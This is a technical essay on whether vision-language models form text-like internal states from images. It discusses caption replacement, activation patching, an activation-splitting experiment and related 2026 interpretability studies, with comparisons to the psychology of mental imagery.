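Caption replacement compares only final answers, so it can't tell the word model from the map model. The text-like claim is true only of the word model, but both models answer "Three" from the photo and from the caption. If the researcher changes the caption to "Five white cups", both answer "Five". The models can also make the same mistake. When two of the three cups touch, the map model finds only two clumps and answers "Two", and the word model may form the state for "two cups" from the same photo.

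Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1970s, when they debated whether people have image-like mental representations. In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, Anderson (1978) argued that very different representations can lead to identical predictions about behavior, because a theorist can adjust the processes that operate on them. He concluded that, "barring decisive physiological data", behavior couldn't establish whether a mental image is pictorial or propositional (made up of abstract statements).

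Hayes-Roth (1978) replied in *Distinguishing theories of representation* that Anderson's theorem didn't support this conclusion. One of the fallacies he listed was treating two theories as equally credible because one can account for data that support the other. In the cups example, the map model miscounts touching cups because of how it counts, while the word model miscounts them only because we assumed it would. If a real VLM kept counting touching cups as one, that would be some evidence for a map, even though a word model could produce the same answers.

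Psychologists could use response times as evidence in the imagery debate, but VLM researchers usually can't. In the debate's best-known experiment, people took longer to match two drawings of an object the further they had to rotate one of them in their minds. A VLM normally uses the same number of layers for every one-word answer, however hard the question. But researchers can read and change every activation in an open model, which gives them the counterpart of Anderson's physiological data.

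A VLM can learn to use states that aren't text-like. Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained WM-VLM to solve rotation puzzles by generating image vectors of the rotated shape partway through its written reasoning. It solved 87.5% of the two-dimensional puzzles, compared with 48.3% for the same base model trained to reason only in text. Removing or corrupting the generated vectors sharply reduced accuracy. On one set of three-dimensional puzzles, WM-VLM was right 92.8% of the time when its vectors matched the correct shape best, and 59.3% of the time when they didn't. Part of that difference may be due to some shapes being easier.

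Ordinary VLMs may combine both kinds of computation. In *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Prakash and colleagues (2026) studied five VLMs with pictures of three objects in a row. The models had to name, for example, the color of the square next to another square. Simple classifiers could determine an object's place in the row from the image vectors as soon as the vectors entered the language model. The vectors for the background near an object also indicated its place, so information about the layout was spread across the image vectors.

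The middle layers of the language model then added an order code at the objects' own positions, much as language models do when they read a list. The encoder's layout influenced the answers more, and the order code mattered mainly when that layout was degraded or missing. For spatial questions, these VLMs therefore share something with both imaginary models, but more with the map model.

### What patching adds

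Activation patching can test whether a model's later layers can produce the answer from text-derived activations. If these activations replace the ones at the image positions early enough and the answer follows their content, then the layers after the swap can do this for the questions tested.

Both imaginary models could pass this test. Their later layers can use the word "three" in a caption, and may be able to use its activation just as well at an image position. In a VLM built from a language model, those layers were trained on text before they processed any images. Success is therefore fairly likely whether or not photos normally produce text-like states, so it is weak evidence that they do. In Venhoff and colleagues' experiment, text-derived outputs corrected LLaVA's answers even though the photo apparently hadn't produced equivalent outputs in time.

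Their analysis of ordinary runs bears more directly on whether the models use text-like representations, and it suggests that models differ. They estimated how much each layer contributed to correct answers about a named or pictured subject. In the text-only models, early layers contributed at the name's tokens, and middle and late layers contributed at the last position. With a photo, the three LLaVA models relied only on the middle and late layers, while Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B also used the early ones. The team also trained classifiers on each layer's activations to identify what a photo showed. The classifiers did badly on LLaVA's early layers but well on all layers of the other two models.

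The claim that the model relies on text-like representations is therefore more plausible for Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL than for LLaVA. But a model can use the same layers for photos and names without forming the same states. Nikankin and colleagues studied three VLMs, including Gemma-3-12B, and found that the image and text versions of a task shared only 18% of their components on average.

### The best case for text-like states

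The following hypothetical result would be much more convincing. An experimenter overwrites the image positions with activations from the caption "Three red cups stand on a glass table", although the photo shows white cups on a wooden table. The model answers "Red" when asked about the cups and "Glass" when asked about the table, so the answers can't have come from the photo. The same replacement works for dozens of unrelated questions, and the experimenter can prepare it without tailoring it to any of them, since the question comes after the image. With activations from a correct caption, the model makes the same unusual mistakes as with the photo, such as counting four handles on three cups.

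The preserved answers would then be hard to attribute to luck or leftover information. A simple explanation, though not the only one, would be that the later layers have one way of reading the image positions, and that text-derived activations work there because photos normally produce similar ones.

One possible explanation for a preserved answer is that the model has redundant routes to it. In the VLMs that Cui and colleagues studied, the order code contributed more when the encoder's layout signal was missing. Overwriting the image positions removes that signal, so the preserved answers might come from a backup route that the model hardly uses when it has the photo.

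Redundancy can also hide the effect of removing part of a model. Shanbhag and colleagues disabled the attention heads that contributed most to processing images. Question-answering accuracy was 68% before, 72% with five or ten heads disabled, and 68% with 20. The share of captions that a judge model accepted fell from 83% to 66%, so the heads mattered for describing images even though disabling them did not lower question-answering accuracy.

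Text-derived activations may also engage components that a photo doesn't use. Nikankin and colleagues found virtually no overlap between the components that process a picture and those that process the equivalent text. If the activations for "red cups" engage the text components, the answers will follow every false detail in the caption, and the experiment will have tested how the model processes text instead of how it uses photos. Šekrst and Geld raise a similar objection to an experiment that used only text. In that experiment, researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in a description and steered the model with the resulting change in the rebuilt activation, which altered the model's choices. Šekrst and Geld point out that the model may have responded just as it would to a prompt that contained the same statement.

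The remaining difficulty is that late activations largely determine the answer, so a photo and a caption that lead to the same answer would produce similar late activations even in the map model.

In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish a shared representation of a number from preparation for the same output. They gave Gemma 4 12B calculations such as 17 + 35, either as text or printed in an image. For each type of input, they searched separately for 22 directions at the last position in layer 43 of 48, such that swapping the values along them between two runs would swap the answers.

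When the researchers used directions found in text runs on image runs, or the reverse, the directions had 53.2% of the effect of those found for that type of input. Directions swapped between addition and subtraction within one type of input kept 77.3% of the effect. The researchers then took the change between two text prompts, rotated and rescaled it, and added it to an image run. This transfer and its reverse produced 91.4% of the normal effect. Rescaling without the rotation had almost no effect.

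To check whether text and images merely led the model to prepare the same next digit, the researchers separated nine directions that the output layer uses to choose that digit from 13 that it can't detect. Those 13 also encoded the number, with much the same geometry for text and images. When two results shared a first digit, such as 52 and 57, replacing one number with the other in those 13 directions left the first digit unchanged but changed the second to the replacement's in 77.6% of cases.

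This is good evidence that images and text can lead to the same numerical content. The form of that content is only partly the same, because directions found with text lose much of their effect in image runs until the researchers rotate and rescale the changes. The images also showed printed calculations rather than objects to count, and the researchers ran the test near the model's output.

*Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) examines the image positions of the same model. Their activations first vary along directions that language hardly uses, then shift toward the language directions around the depth at which the answer stops depending on the image positions. A comparison model with a full image encoder showed a different pattern. Nikankin and colleagues also found that image activations came to resemble text activations mainly after information had moved from them to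 other positions. This timing could mean that the model gives image activations a text-like form so that other positions can use them, or that the resemblance develops too late to matter.

Similarity between text and image activations also doesn't show which came to resemble the other. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) investigates whether training on images makes a model process text in a more vision-like way. It removes the direction that separates average text representations from average image representations while the model reads only text, then measures the change in performance. If training has this effect, text and image activations could match without the model turning images into anything like words.

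### Splitting an activation in two

A stronger test would start with the activation that the photo normally produces and divide it into two parts. For each image position, write

h = m + s + r

where h is the activation, m is the average image activation at that layer, s is the part that a simple formula can predict from the caption's activations, and r is the remainder. The experimenter fits the formula on other photos and captions. Then, with a recipient photo of three cups and a donor photo of five, there are four runs:

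| Run | Activation at the image positions |
|---|---|
| Patch the text-predictable part | m + s of donor + r of recipient |
| Patch the remainder | m + s of recipient + r of donor |
| Remove the text-predictable part | m + r of recipient |
| Remove the remainder | m + s of recipient |

In the word model, the number is in the text-predictable part, so patching that part should change the answer to "Five". In the map model, a caption that gives the number but not the locations can predict only an average over all the ways of arranging three cups. The actual locations are in the remainder, so patching the remainder should change the answer.

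| Part that changes the answer to "Five" when patched | Part whose removal destroys "Three" | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Text-predictable part | Text-predictable part | The model gets the number from content that text predicts |
| Remainder | Remainder | The model gets the number from something the caption doesn't predict |
| Whichever part has more influence | Neither | Both parts contain the number, and each is enough alone |
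| Neither | Both | The model needs the two together, or the edits damaged the activations |

Removing random directions with the same amount of variation would help detect damage.

The split can still go wrong in two ways. If the captions describe where each cup stands, the formula may predict the map, which would then count as text-predictable even though it is unlike text in form. If the captions omit a chipped handle, the chip will be part of the remainder even if the model represents it much as it would represent the words. So the captions should mention the facts in the questions but not the details that a model using a map would work them out from. The formula should also be simple, for the same reason that any conversion from text to image activations should be.

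No published study seems to have carried out all four runs. Billa (2026), in *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, came closest, by removing each of two parts from the vectors that enter the language model. Billa sorted the directions in which image vectors vary by

alignment = variance of text vectors / variance of image vectors

along each direction. Those below 0.5 counted as image-specific and the rest as text-aligned. The experiment compared two VLMs that differed only in their encoders. One encoder, SigLIP, had learned to match images with text, and the other, DINOv2, hadn't. The outcome was the change in the model's loss, which is lower when it predicts text better.

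| Encoder | Directions removed | Share of image variance | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Image-specific | 71.0% | −11.1% |
| DINOv2 | Text-aligned | 29.0% | −0.07% |
| DINOv2 | Random | 39.1% | −5.1% |
| SigLIP | Image-specific | 24.6% | −0.5% |
| SigLIP | Text-aligned | 36.2% | −0.7% |
| SigLIP | Random | 10.6% | −0.2% |

Billa concludes that the image-specific directions interfere with the language model, which is plausible for DINOv2. But if the VLMs relied on the text-aligned directions, removing them should have raised the loss, which it didn't do in either model. Even removing random directions lowered the loss. The loss may therefore be a poor guide to whether a VLM can still answer questions about an image. A speech model did show the expected contrast. Removing five text-aligned directions, which accounted for only 1.8% of the variance, raised its loss by 1.0%, while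 removing five speech-specific directions, which accounted for 97.6%, lowered it by 0.1%.

Billa's study also shows that if removing the remainder leaves an answer unchanged, the remainder may still contain relevant information that the model hasn't learned to use. Classifiers could identify the objects in a photo from the final layer of the DINOv2 model 55 times as often as chance, so that layer still contained the information. In another speech model, training only the language model to recognize emotions raised accuracy from 17.3% to 61.8%.

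Other studies have tried parts of the design. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) removes the part of an activation that is linearly related to the question's text and trains a classifier on the rest. The classifier shows what the rest contains but not whether the model uses it. *Through the LENS* can move activations toward a chosen component at the image positions only, which is close to patching one part alone.

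*When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) removed a component common to text in general from late image activations. Before the removal, the logit lens mostly gave punctuation and words such as "a" and "in". Afterwards it gave words that fitted the image, such as "bench" and "refrigerator". The removed component seems to have represented grammar more than content, so the word-like content was in the remainder. To test whether the model relies on text-like representations, a split of the activations has to put content such as "bench" in the part predicted from text, so the prediction should come from a caption of the same image.

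### What a lost answer shows

A model may use text-like states even if its answer changes when a caption replaces the photo, because those states may contain details that the caption omits. Suppose the model represents the photo as the internal equivalent of "three white cups, one with a chipped handle". If the caption doesn't mention the chip, the model will no longer be able to answer a question about damage, even though its representation of the photo is text-like.

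Adding the missing words to the caption would show whether the omission was the cause. If the answer is still wrong, the model may be unable to draw the conclusion from text. Larkin and Simon give a similar explanation for why some physics students refuse to draw diagrams. Students who haven't learned to make inferences from a diagram gain little from it, even if it contains everything they need.

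In a patching experiment, the form of the inserted activations can also cause the loss. In *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026), the later layers of a VLM received only selected activations from an intermediate layer. Accuracy was 75.9% with all the activations from a run with the image and 35.6% with only the question's activations from a text-only run. Adding the raw image features to the question's activations didn't improve accuracy. The raw features contained information from the image, but the later layers couldn't use it in that form. Text-derived activations at image positions could fail for the same reason.

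A lost answer is more informative if the model can answer correctly from the same caption in an ordinary prompt, the converted activations work for other questions about the same photo, and an equally large random change leaves the answer intact. The loss then suggests that the photo normally supplies something the text-derived activations lack. In the map model, that would be the locations of the cups. But it could also be the number itself, in a text-like state that the conversion failed to reproduce. Patching the two parts of the photo's own activation separately would help decide between these two explanations.
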